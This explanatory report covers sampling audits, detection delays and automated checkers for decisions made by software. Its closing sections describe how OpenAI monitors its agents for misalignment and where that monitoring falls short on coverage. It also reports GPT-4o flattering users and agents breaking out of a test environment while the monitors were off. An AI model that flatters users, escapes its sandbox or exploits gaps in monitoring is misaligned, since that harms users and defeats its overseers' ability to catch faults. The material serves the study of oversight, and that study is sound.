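# Monitoring automated decisions after handover: sampling audits and the time it takes to detect a fault

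## What happens between a faulty decision rule and its discovery

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether to renew a prescription, suspend a benefit or accept a change to a computer program. The software may apply rules that people wrote or a machine-learning model trained on past cases.

Organisations usually automate a whole *decision class* at once, which is a group of similar decisions, such as all renewals of blood-pressure medicine. The *handover* is the point from which decisions in the class take effect without a person approving each one. A doctor may still review some of the renewals, but only after the patient has the tablets.

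*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide for company boards from the Australian Gradient Institute, points out that a clerk who keeps making the same mistake affects only the cases that clerk handles, while one error in an automated system can affect every customer at once. A person may also notice when something looks wrong. A bank manager who reads an absurdly high income on a loan form will probably ask about it, but software will do so only if someone wrote that check beforehand. Managers often check their staff's work late or look at only a small sample, and an organisation that keeps these habits after handover is supervising a much larger risk just as loosely.

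### Why testing beforehand is not enough

An organisation should test a rule on old cases before handover, but a good result goes out of date. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that such tests take place mostly in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use.

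A rule that passed its tests can become faulty when its inputs change. Suppose the renewal rule uses each patient's latest kidney test, because some blood-pressure medicines need closer supervision when the kidneys work poorly. A laboratory then starts reporting the result in a different unit. The rule itself hasn't changed, but a worryingly high value now looks low, so the software renews prescriptions that it should have sent to a doctor.

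A decision rule can also become faulty when the law changes and the software does not. Until 2022, Australian law required officials to reduce or cancel the income support of job seekers who persistently missed obligations, such as appointments and job interviews, without a reasonable excuse. An Act of April 2022 made this discretionary, so someone had to consider the person's circumstances first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) records that the responsible agencies did not update their processes and computer systems to match, and automatic cancellations continued. These affected 964 job seekers before the employment department paused them on 4 July 2024. The software would have correctly passed a test before April 2022, and the agencies' quality assurance after the change did not find the error.

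Sometimes the test set lacks the cases that matter. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its ChatGPT chatbot, that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honest advice. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluation and user trial results. A chatbot's answers are less constrained than a prescription renewal, but tests for any class of decision can have the same gap.

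### Stray errors and faults

Every decision class has some stray errors. For example, two patients share a name or a scanned letter is illegible, and one renewal comes out wrong. Correcting a stray error resolves it. A *fault* is a defect in the rule, model or data that makes decisions systematically wrong. The change of unit is a fault because patients of that laboratory with poor kidney results keep getting wrong renewals until someone intervenes. The *baseline error rate* is the share of decisions that are wrong when no new fault is present.

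Suppose the renewal service makes 2,000 automated decisions a day and 1% of them, or 20, are wrong at baseline. The laboratory fault makes another 0.5% wrong, which adds 10 wrong decisions a day.

| Time since the fault began | Decisions made | Wrong at baseline | Wrong because of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 days | 60,000 | 600 | 300 |
| 365 days | 730,000 | 7,300 | 3,650 |

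The last column counts decisions, not people. If patients renew every three months, the same person may get four wrong renewals in a year, so 3,650 wrong decisions could fall on roughly 900 patients. Four unsafe renewals in a row are likely to harm a patient more than a single one would.

In every row, baseline errors also outnumber those caused by the fault, which makes the fault hard to see. Even if a member of staff saw all 30 wrong decisions in a day, few would look unusual, and the baseline of 20 varies by four or five either way by chance alone.

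When a fault appears after handover, the organisation can compare decisions from before and after it began. A fault present from the first day allows no such comparison. Its wrong decisions are included in whatever the organisation measures as its baseline, so 1.5% looks like the service's normal error rate.

HMRC, the UK tax authority, piloted a scheme that matched Child Benefit records against airline data to find claimants who had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee notes a Treasury Committee finding that HMRC removed employment checks when it expanded the scheme, so the version that went live in 2025 lacked a safeguard from the start. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that in the 2024 pilot, HMRC confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated as ineligible claimants.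 In the first full rollout, with 23,794 enquiries, the share was 38%. Without the pilot for comparison, 38% might have seemed normal. The figures do not show how much of the fall came from the missing checks.

Later faults often come from an update. In March and April 2026 the AI company Anthropic made three changes that worsened its coding assistant, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one change was meant to clear old reasoning from a session once, after the session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because the bug appeared only in those idle sessions.

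Even without an update, a fault can come from a data feed, as it did with the laboratory, or from a change in the population. Caetano and colleagues mention Covid-19 diagnosis models that researchers had trained on data from a particular hospital or type of equipment, with no assurance that they would work elsewhere. The renewal service would run a similar risk if it took on a clinic with much older patients.

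### The stages of a fault

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives dates for most stages of one fault. Its *onset*, when the defect enters the system, was 5 August 2025. From that day, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, went to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long inputs, and the answers to those requests got worse. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, close to the 0.5% in the renewals example.

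The *first wrong decision* came on the same day, but it can come much later. The same postmortem describes another bug, in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips, which a workaround had hidden since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had solved the underlying problem, and wrong outputs followed.

The next stage is the *first visible trace*, evidence that somebody could in principle notice. For the routing error, this was a number of user complaints in early August, which Anthropic found hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. *Recognition*, when the organisation knows that it has a fault and not just chance variation, took longer. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 29 August, a routine change in how it spread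 traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped that day, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, twenty times the initial share.

The *stop* is the point after which the fault produces no new wrong decisions. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished the rollout by 16 September on its own platform and Google's, and by 18 September on Amazon's. A stop can also be incomplete. The Australian department paused its cancellations in July 2024, but only under one section of the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that a further 45 job seekers lost their payments through automated decisions under another section, which the department did not pause until 24 September.

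Stopping a faulty rule does not undo the harm it has already done. A *look-back* is a search through past decisions for everyone the fault affected, so that the organisation can correct each case. Anthropic calculated that about 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the routing error had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This is well above the share of requests misrouted in even the worst hour, because one person sends many requests. In a look-back, the renewal service would have to find every patient of that laboratory whose prescription went through after the unit changed, which it can do only if it recorded which result each decision relied on.

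*Correction* comes last, and its form depends on the harm. The renewal service would have to call patients in and perhaps change their medicine. In April 2026 Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers, which did not require finding the people affected. The Ombudsman suggested that the Australian agencies consider large-scale remedies, which would be quicker for everyone involved, as well as case-by-case ones.

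### Which stretch a delay measures

The *detection delay* is the time from the first decision affected by a fault to when the organisation recognises the fault. For the routing error, it was between three weeks and 30 days. Published figures often cover a different period. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's status page, which dated the problem from 5 August to 4 September, or 30 days from onset to the first fix. Counting until the fix was fully rolled out on Amazon's platform gives 44 days.

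The Child Benefit case measures time from a different starting point. HMRC took steps to improve the process within two to four weeks "of problems emerging", according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. That figure excludes any time that passed before the problems became visible.

| Case | Length | Clock starts | Clock stops |
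|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, status page quoted by Willison | 30 days | Onset | First fix |
| Routing error, full rollout, Anthropic | 44 days | Onset | Fix complete on all platforms |
| Idle-session bug, Anthropic | Over a week | No date given | Engineers confirm the cause |
| Child Benefit, National Audit Office | 2–4 weeks | Problems emerge | HMRC takes steps to improve |
| GPT-4o update, OpenAI | 3 days | Rollout begins | Recognition |
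| Australian cancellations, Commonwealth Ombudsman | About 27 months | Act changes the law | First pause |

The second column is not a fair basis for ranking these organisations, because its figures end at different points. OpenAI's three days end when it recognised the problem, and the full rollback took until about the fifth day. The Australian figure of 27 months ends at the pause. The Ombudsman found a significant delay between the department identifying the problem and acting on it, so detection took less than 27 months. The volume of decisions also affects how easily staff notice a fault. The 964 cancellations come to little more than one a day, which gives staff far less to notice than a chatbot whose users all get the new version within two days.

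Patients of the renewal service receive another 10 wrong decisions each day the faulty rule runs, both before and after someone recognizes the fault. Better monitoring shortens the time to recognition, while the time from recognition to stopping the rule depends on someone having the authority and the technical means to switch it off.

Part of the detection delay may be outside the organisation's control. The *label delay* is the time between a decision and the evidence that shows whether it was right. If kidney damage from an unsafe renewal takes 90 days to appear in a patient's records, the service will have made 900 extra wrong decisions before the first can be judged by its result.

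### Four ways of watching

An organisation can set a *detection window* in advance, which is the time within which its monitoring should catch a fault of a given size with a given probability. For example, it might aim for a 95% chance of catching, within 30 days, a fault that makes an extra 0.5% of decisions wrong. A shorter window usually requires more work or produces more *false alarms*, which are warnings when no fault is present. Staff who chase too many false alarms may stop taking warnings seriously.

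There are four main views of how to do the watching:

- Supporters of the *sampling audit* want people to review a selected part of the decisions after they have taken effect, preferably a random part; the share they select is the *audit fraction*, so 100 renewals out of 2,000 make an audit fraction of 5%.
- Others would rather use a *checker*, a second automated system that judges the decisions of the first, because it can go through all 2,000.
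- Those who favour statistical monitoring would follow what happens after the decisions, such as complaints, reversals and hospital admissions, and investigate when the figures shift.
- Some hold that a person should review certain decisions before they take effect, even though this takes back part of the handover.

The four camps disagree about how fast each method would detect a fault like the laboratory's. They also disagree about when an organisation may check less, because a year without a discovered fault may mean either that the rule is sound or that the checks are weak. Another open question is whose verdict counts as true, since both a doctor who reviews a renewal and a checker can be wrong. Somebody also has to set the standard for detection time. Choosing a 30-day window means accepting that a fault of this size may produce 300 wrong renewals before anyone notices, and the service,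 its regulator and its patients may disagree about whether that number is acceptable.

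## The case for auditing a random sample

Supporters of sampling audits argue that an organisation can monitor 2,000 renewals a day by having doctors review 100 of them thoroughly. If one review takes five minutes, 100 reviews take a little over eight hours, or about one doctor's working day. Reviewing all 2,000 would take 167 hours a day, which is the work the service wanted to avoid by automating.

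Auditing a random sample also doesn't require anyone to predict what might go wrong. Few people would think to write an automatic check for a laboratory changing its units, but a doctor who reads the whole patient record may notice an error that nobody has listed. Every renewal has the same chance of selection, so the sample can include any kind of error, even in cases the software does not flag as unusual.

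Auditing a random sample also gives the service an error rate with a known margin of error. Suppose doctors audit 3,000 renewals over 30 days and find 30 of them wrong. The estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.36 percentage points either way. About 95 of 100 such samples would produce a range that includes the true rate. Complaints give no comparable figure because the patients who complain are not a random selection. For example, a patient whose unsafe tablets arrive on time has no obvious reason to complain.

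### From factory lots to automated decisions

The mathematics of sampling audits comes from *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector tests part of a batch of goods to decide whether to accept all of it. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Dodge and Romig used probability theory to protect the buyer from bad batches at the least inspection expense. Both worked on telephone equipment for the Bell System in the United States. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) attributes the method's spread in the Second World War to the need to assure the quality of wartime material.

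In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) describe a procedure in which an inspector draws a random sample from a batch, or *lot*, and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than an allowed number of defective pieces. Otherwise the inspector checks every remaining piece. The buyer chooses the worst share of defects it will tolerate and the *consumer's risk*, the chance of accepting a lot that is exactly that bad. Dodge and Romig set this risk at 10%.

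One of their examples is a lot of 1,000 pieces with a tolerance of 3% defective, from a factory that normally produces 0.45%. The inspector could check 75 pieces and allow no defects, or check 170 and allow two. Both plans give the buyer the same protection, but the plan with the smaller sample requires more checking overall. It would fail 29% of normal lots, and the inspector would then have to check every piece in them. The average would be 340 pieces per lot, compared with 205 under the other plan. An organisation that investigates its whole decision class after every wrong renewal would waste effort in the same way.

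A factory lot can wait in a warehouse until the inspector has finished, but an automated renewal has already reached the patient by the time it is audited. Checking the other renewals in the lot therefore means reviewing past decisions, some of which may already have caused harm.

### Who samples automated decisions now

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, samples the work of software that finds some applicants eligible for a visa or work permit. The handover covers only the eligibility step, and an officer still makes the final decision. For permits under International Experience Canada, a work and travel programme, IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* records that the department planned to check a random sample in full by hand twice a week. For visitor visas, IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident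 Visa Applications* (2022) describes a similar arrangement, in which staff fully review a certain percentage of the applications that the system selected for a positive finding, to learn whether the system is working as intended. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* still lists the visitor-visa system among its automated tools.

Meta says it audits the automated risk decisions on projects that no human assesses (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Allyn and Bond reported for NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, which ask, for example, whether a new feature could violate users' privacy or harm minors. According to internal documents they obtained, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an instant decision that lists the risks and what the team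 must do about them before launch. Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions.

Meta disputes part of this account. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, says in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He describes software that applies rules written by people and passes any issue it flags, or that the rules do not cover, to a human. This difference matters less for auditing than it may seem, because rules written by people can also become faulty, as the one behind the Australian benefit cancellations did when the law changed.

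Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts double-check for accuracy and carry out ongoing oversight. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* had earlier reported that the company laid off more than 100 people from those teams. According to a memo quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, automation has made compliance outcomes "more accurate and reliable". Audit results could support that claim, but neither Protti's post nor the description of risk review in Meta's *Privacy progress update* gives an audit fraction or error rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell how quickly Meta's audits would catch a faulty rule.

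### How soon a sample catches a fault

An organisation can estimate how long an audit will take to detect a fault from four numbers: the number of decisions a day (N), the audit fraction (f), the share of all decisions that the fault makes wrong (p) and the reviewers' *sensitivity* (s). Sensitivity is the chance that a reviewer recognises a wrong decision as wrong.

The fault produces Np wrong decisions a day. Auditors select a fraction f of these and recognise a fraction s of what they select, so they catch Nfps a day on average. The mean time to the first caught error, in days, is

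1 / (N × f × p × s)

If a system processes 2,000 renewals a day and a fault makes 0.5% of them wrong, auditors who check a random 5% and recognize every error they see will catch an average of half an error a day. They will take two days on average to find the first one.

The chance that the auditors have caught nothing after t days is about e^(−Nfpst), which falls to 5% when Nfpst reaches 3. They therefore have a 95% chance of at least one catch within three times the mean detection time, which is six days here.

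Multiplying the mean time by the Np wrong decisions a day gives the expected number of wrong decisions up to the first catch:

Np × 1 / (Nfps) = 1 / (f × s)

N and p cancel out, so the average number of wrong decisions made by the time auditors catch one doesn't depend on the size of the service or the fault. With f at 5% and s at 1, auditors have a one-in-20 chance of catching each wrong decision, so on average 20 occur by the time they catch one. A smaller fault takes longer to find, but it also produces wrong decisions more slowly. If reviewers missed half of the errors they looked at, the average detection time would double to four days and the number of wrong renewals to 40.

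The time it takes to detect a fault can vary widely even when the number of wrong decisions made before detection stays the same. Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. Suppose software settled 90% of them, auditors checked 5% of the software's decisions, and a fault made 0.5% of those decisions wrong. Auditors would take about two and a half months on average to catch the first error, again after 20 wrong decisions. Since any one of these could concern a feature with billions of users, a company in this position has good reason to audit a much larger share.

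These figures are correct only if a reviewer looks at each case on the day it is selected. If the doctors review their sample once a month, a selected case waits about 15 days on average, and the fault produces another 150 wrong renewals in the meantime.

| Audit fraction | Audits a day | Mean time to first caught error | Time for a 95% chance | Wrong renewals by first catch, same-day review | Wrong renewals by first catch, monthly review |
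|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 10 days | 30 days | 100 | 250 |
| 5% | 100 | 2 days | 6 days | 20 | 170 |
| 10% | 200 | 1 day | 3 days | 10 | 160 |
| 20% | 400 | Half a day | 1.5 days | 5 | 155 |

The two time columns assume same-day review, and the last two columns are averages. Under monthly review, raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% prevents only 10 wrong renewals per fault and requires 100 more audits every day. Moving from monthly to weekly review prevents about 115 without any more audits. With Canada's twice-weekly draw, the average wait would be under two days if staff review the cases promptly.

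### Counting errors or asking why

Doctors who audit 100 renewals a day will find about one wrong renewal a day at baseline, and the laboratory fault adds one more every two days. If they only record whether each renewal was right or wrong, they can't recognise the fault until the total is too high to be chance.

Suppose the service accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.5%. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The number of audited cases it needs is

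n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the baseline rate of 1%, p₁ is the raised rate of 1.5%, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The required sample size is about 2,800. A sample that size would contain on average 28 errors at baseline, give or take about five, and 42 with the fault. At 100 audits a day, collecting it takes 28 days, by which time the fault has caused 280 wrong renewals.

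Even this assumes the service knows its baseline exactly. If it has to estimate the baseline from an equally large earlier sample, it needs about 6,100 audited cases from each period, or two months of auditing after the fault begins. A sequential test, which updates the result after every case, can shorten the wait, but it still needs enough cases to distinguish the fault from the baseline.

Much smaller samples are often enough when a single failure is reason to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI researchers about work done largely by AI, to check that somebody responsible understands it. By the paper's calculation, if 5% of projects would fail such an audit, 45 randomly chosen audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 audits give 99%. One failure is enough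 under this proposal because it pauses any release that depends on the work. By the same calculation, the renewal service needs about 600 audits, or the six days shown in the table, for a 95% chance of including one of the laboratory's errors. But those 600 cases would also include about six stray errors, and the doctors could not tell from a count which error came from the fault.

A doctor who asks why each renewal was wrong may be able to recognise a fault from two cases. Suppose the doctor reviews an unsafe renewal and sees that the patient's creatinine, a blood measurement that rises when the kidneys work poorly, was 175 three months ago and is 2.0 now. No patient improves that much, and the two numbers describe almost the same level in different units. The doctor might take the first such case for a typing error, but a second from the same laboratory would be much harder to dismiss.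 The second case turns up after four days on average, when the fault has caused about 40 wrong renewals instead of 280.

Asking why can also expose a fault that has been present since handover. Counting is of little use for such a fault because its errors are already part of the baseline, but the creatinine result looks strange from the first day.

The UK's Financial Reporting Council requires financial auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every deviation or misstatement they find in a sample. They may treat one as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only with a high degree of certainty that it does not represent the rest. Under a similar rule, the renewal service's doctors could not treat a wrong renewal as a stray error just because it looked like one.

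This works only if the record shows which laboratory result the software used and the doctors have enough time to look into it. Somebody also has to compare their findings, because if five doctors share the sample, the first two cases from the laboratory will probably go to different doctors, and each may think the error is a one-off. Some faults have no cause that a reviewer could find in a single case. If a machine-learning model has become slightly worse on all kinds of cases, counting errors may be the only way to detect it.

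### Directing the sample towards risk

With a simple random sample, doctors spend most of their time on easy cases. Suppose that 1% of renewals, or 20 a day, are for patients who also take lithium, a psychiatric medicine that can build up to dangerous levels when taken with some blood-pressure tablets. After an update, the software overlooks some lithium prescriptions, and a tenth of these patients' renewals, or two a day, become unsafe. A 5% random sample includes about one lithium patient a day. The doctors will catch the first unsafe renewal after 10 days on average, and need 30 days for a 95% chance of catching one.

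In a *stratified* sample, the service divides its decisions into groups and draws at random within each group. Dodge and Romig recommended this when quality varies within a lot, with each part of the lot represented in proportion to its size. For the lithium patients, grouping decisions by day would guarantee one audit every day, but the average delay would still be 10 days.

To shorten it, the doctors have to review risky cases at a higher rate than the others, which makes the sample *risk-weighted*. Financial auditors do something similar when they give larger amounts a greater chance of selection. IAASA's *ISA 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit sampling, covers this in an appendix on stratification and value-weighted selection.

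If the doctors review all 20 lithium renewals and spread their other 80 audits over the remaining 1,980 patients, they will catch the first unsafe lithium renewal in half a day on average. The share audited for everyone else drops to about 4%. If none of the laboratory's patients take lithium, the laboratory fault takes two and a half days to catch instead of two, and causes 25 wrong renewals by then instead of 20. That seems worthwhile if the lithium errors are more dangerous.

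The service then has to correct its error rate for the uneven selection. Doctors review every lithium renewal but only about one in 25 of the other patients' renewals, so the service counts each wrong renewal found among the other patients as about 25 and each wrong lithium renewal as one. This correction is called *inverse probability weighting*. Without it, the service would appear to get worse whenever doctors reviewed more of the risky patients.

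Auditing only the cases that the software rates as doubtful would miss the laboratory fault. The software reads a dangerous kidney result as a healthy one, so it would not rate the unsafe renewals as doubtful, and no doctor would ever look at them.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, keep a random portion for this reason. In their method, an expert reviews every decision with a confidence score below some threshold, and each of the others with a small spot-check probability γ. The expert corrects any error before the decision becomes final, but the logic of selection is the same for audits afterwards. Whenever a spot check turns up an error, the threshold rises and the expert reviews more decisions. Whenever the expert finds an error below the threshold, it falls slightly. The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape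 review close to a chosen target. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the gap between the actual share and the target is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where η sets how far the threshold moves at each step and n is the expected number of errors the AI has made so far. The result holds however poor the confidence scores are, although poor scores mean more work for the expert. It does require some spot checks, since 1/γ grows without limit as γ approaches zero. With the renewal service's 7,300 baseline errors a year and η at 0.01, spot checks on 5% of the confident decisions keep the gap within 1.6 percentage points. Spot checks on only 0.1% of them allow a gap of 15 points.

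Bodkin and colleagues limit auditors' discretion to protect the random portion of the audits. Auditors may choose projects because of warning signs, and may decide after a preliminary look that a full audit is unnecessary. But they must fully audit any project selected at random. Otherwise, they might skip projects that look fine but have problems.

### How large the audit fraction should be

A larger audit fraction means that auditors catch faults earlier, but it also costs more, so there should be a fraction at which the total cost is lowest. Let c be the cost of one audit, h the harm from one wrong decision expressed in money, and λ the number of new faults per day. Audits cost cNf a day. Each fault causes 1/(fs) wrong decisions before the first catch, so faults cost λh/(fs) a day on average. The total is

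cNf + λh / (fs)

As f increases, the first term rises and the second falls. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to f is zero, which is where cN = λh/(f²s). Solving for f gives

f = √( λh / (cNs) )

Suppose an audit costs $10, a wrong renewal does $1,000 of harm, two faults appear each year and reviewers make no mistakes. The best audit fraction is then about 1.7%, or 33 renewals a day, with audits costing about $330 a day and faults doing about $330 of harm. Auditing 5% would bring the total to $1,110 a day, because the extra audits would cost more than the harm they prevent. A 5% audit fraction is the best choice only if a wrong renewal does about $9,000 of harm.

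Nobody knows these inputs precisely, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in them. If the service overestimates the harm by a factor of four, it will audit twice as many renewals as it should, and its total cost will be 25% above the minimum.

The formula's assumptions deserve more attention than its inputs. It assumes that the service recognises the fault and stops the rule as soon as the doctors catch one error. If the doctors only count errors, about 14 times as many wrong renewals occur before the service recognises the fault, and the best audit fraction rises to about 6%. The formula also assumes that nobody finds the fault another way. If patients or pharmacists would notice it within a day, a smaller sample would be enough. It also treats ten wrong renewals as ten times as bad as one, which understates the harm when the same patient receives several in a row.

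It also leaves out the time cases wait for review. Monthly review adds 150 wrong renewals per fault, whatever the audit fraction. At the prices above, those renewals cost about $820 a day, more than the audits and the rest of the harm combined. A service that reviews monthly should speed up its reviews before adjusting its sample size.

An organisation may also need audits to justify automating at all. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) models a fraud department that may automate a group of decisions only while recent random audits show that the risk is acceptable. If the department audits too few cases, evidence builds up slowly and analysts go on deciding those cases by hand, but auditing too many creates a heavy workload of its own. In one simulation on payment records, which assumed that fraud patterns stayed stable, the department could automate 84.4% of cases.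 People still had to look at 24.1% of all cases, and more than a third of that work was auditing.

Deng also proves that audits of past decisions cannot by themselves establish the current error rate. Two services could have identical audit records until today even though one is now making no errors and the other nothing but errors. To draw any conclusion about the present, an organisation has to assume a limit on how quickly its error rate can change. Deng's method includes such a limit and makes a larger allowance for older audits. The margin of 0.36 percentage points is therefore correct for the 30 days that the doctors sampled, but it may not apply to today's decisions if a fault began yesterday.

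### When decisions multiply and reviewers do not

Critics of sampling doubt that reviewers can keep up. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an essay by Matthew Arthurs, describes an insurer that goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 after introducing AI. The review team does not grow fivefold, so the share it reviews might fall from 10% to 5%. The insurer still has a documented human review, even though people never look at the vast majority of decisions.

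The precision of an error rate depends on how many cases people review, and hardly at all on their share of the total, so the falling share is less worrying than it sounds. In this example, reviews would rise from 100 a week (10% of 1,000) to 250 (5% of 5,000), and the insurer's margin of error would shrink by more than a third. The cost formula also implies that the number of audits should grow with the square root of volume. If 10% was the right fraction at 1,000 decisions, then about 4.5% is right at 5,000.

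The objection is stronger when the number of reviews cannot grow at all. Suppose the renewal service expands from 2,000 renewals a day to 10,000 and its doctors still audit 100. They will measure the error rate as precisely as before and still take two days on average to catch a fault that affects 0.5% of renewals. But that fault will now cause 100 wrong renewals in those two days instead of 20.

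Errors in rare groups are harder to detect. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 is for a patient with a particular inherited disorder. The original service would handle 73 of these renewals a year, and a 5% random sample would include three or four. Even if the doctors find four out of four correct, the true error rate in this group could be 50%, since four correct results would still occur one time in 16. If a fault makes all of these renewals wrong, the doctors will catch the first after about 20 wrong renewals, as with any other fault, but this will take 100 days on average. The service could review every patient with the disorder, but only if somebody has already identified the disorder as a risk.

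The same essay suggests increasing scrutiny after events such as a material change to the model or its data, or a rise in complaints. Many faults begin with an update, so doctors who audit 300 renewals a day in the week after each update, and fewer at other times, will catch those faults sooner for the same yearly effort. This schedule would not help with the laboratory's change of units, because the laboratory told no one at the service about it.

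Even with a well-designed sample, some wrong decisions take effect before anyone catches one. At a 5% audit fraction, there are about 20 per fault. That may be acceptable when the error is a late reminder letter, but much less so when it is a medicine that could kill. Dodge and Romig themselves noted that sampling may not suit a characteristic vital to how the product works, if inspecting every piece is feasible.

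## The case for having a second AI system check every decision

At a 5% audit fraction, 1,900 of the renewal service's 2,000 daily decisions go unread. Supporters of a second AI system want it to check every decision, since software can read each renewal within minutes and pass only the suspicious ones to a doctor.

A checker that reviews every decision raises the audit fraction f to 1 in the formula for sampling audits. If it recognises 90% of wrong renewals, so that s is 0.9, the laboratory fault causes an average of 1/(1 × 0.9), or about 1.1, wrong renewals by the time the checker flags one, compared with 20 under a 5% random audit. At 10 wrong renewals a day, the first correct flag comes in under three hours on average.

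A doctor still has to distinguish that flag from those on sound decisions before the fault is recognized. The 90% figure also has to hold for this particular fault.

### From the log to the corrected rule

A checker can judge a decision only from what the service logs. For a renewal, the log should hold the kidney result with its unit and date, the patient's earlier results, the other medicines and the version of the rule. If it holds only the latest kidney value, the checker relies on the same healthy-looking number as the rule and makes the same mistake.

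The checker may be a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to score each case, or a language model with written instructions, such as "look for anything in this record that should have sent the patient to a doctor". A classifier is cheaper to run but mostly recognises errors that resemble its examples, while a language model given an open question can find errors that nobody listed. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using a reasoning model this way to read real conversations and look for subtle signs in users' reactions that an answer failed to help them, even when the users had not noticed.

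The checker then grades each suspicious decision by severity. A missing note might go into a weekly list, while a dangerous combination of medicines should trigger an immediate alert to a doctor. During *triage*, the doctor who opens the case decides whether the flag is right, corrects the renewal if necessary and records the cause. That record goes to the people who maintain the rule, who can also use it to reduce the checker's mistaken flags. It can't show them which bad decisions the checker missed, because the doctors see only flagged cases.

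Large AI companies split the checker into layers and run the one that needs the least compute first. *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of January 2026* describes two such systems, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which look for misuse by customers. Both start with *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and send only the doubtful cases to a language model.

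OpenAI uses a longer chain of checks to detect misalignment in its own AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Misalignment means behaviour the company did not intend, such as deception or unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers and a human response. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the probes come first, and a language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent reconstructs the cases the model flags. For sensitive work, another automated step compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

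### What OpenAI's figures show

In March 2026, OpenAI gave its first detailed figures on monitoring its internal coding agents. It said that its monitor, the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of the agents' traffic and reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that in five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of *trajectories*, the records of an agent's steps on a task. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

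A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read carefully. No sampling audit could cover that much traffic with so few people. But the figures don't include the number of misses. The monitor may have raised no top-severity alerts because the agents did nothing that serious, or because it failed to recognise it when they did.

OpenAI's best evidence on how often its monitor misses problems is a comparison with employees' reports. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. With five reports, a monitor that catches only 55% of such cases would have a one-in-20 chance of catching all five. With 60 reports, a monitor would need to catch about 95% of cases to have the same chance of catching them all. The comparison also covers only behaviour that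 employees notice, so it would not reveal a problem that neither they nor the monitor could recognise.

Later figures showed lower coverage. In October 2026 METR, an AI safety research group, published the results of a pilot exercise inside OpenAI. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. This is consistent with the March figure, which was for coding alone. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) puts the eligible share of traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at 99.2%.

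A checker can catch errors only in the decisions it reads. One that recognises 90% of wrong decisions but reads 75% of them catches about 68% overall. The unread quarter is unlikely to be random. It may be one department or one type of task, where a fault could continue indefinitely without being flagged. OpenAI had such a gap in July, when its agents broke out of a test environment during evaluations in which, Diario TI notes, the misalignment monitors were not running.

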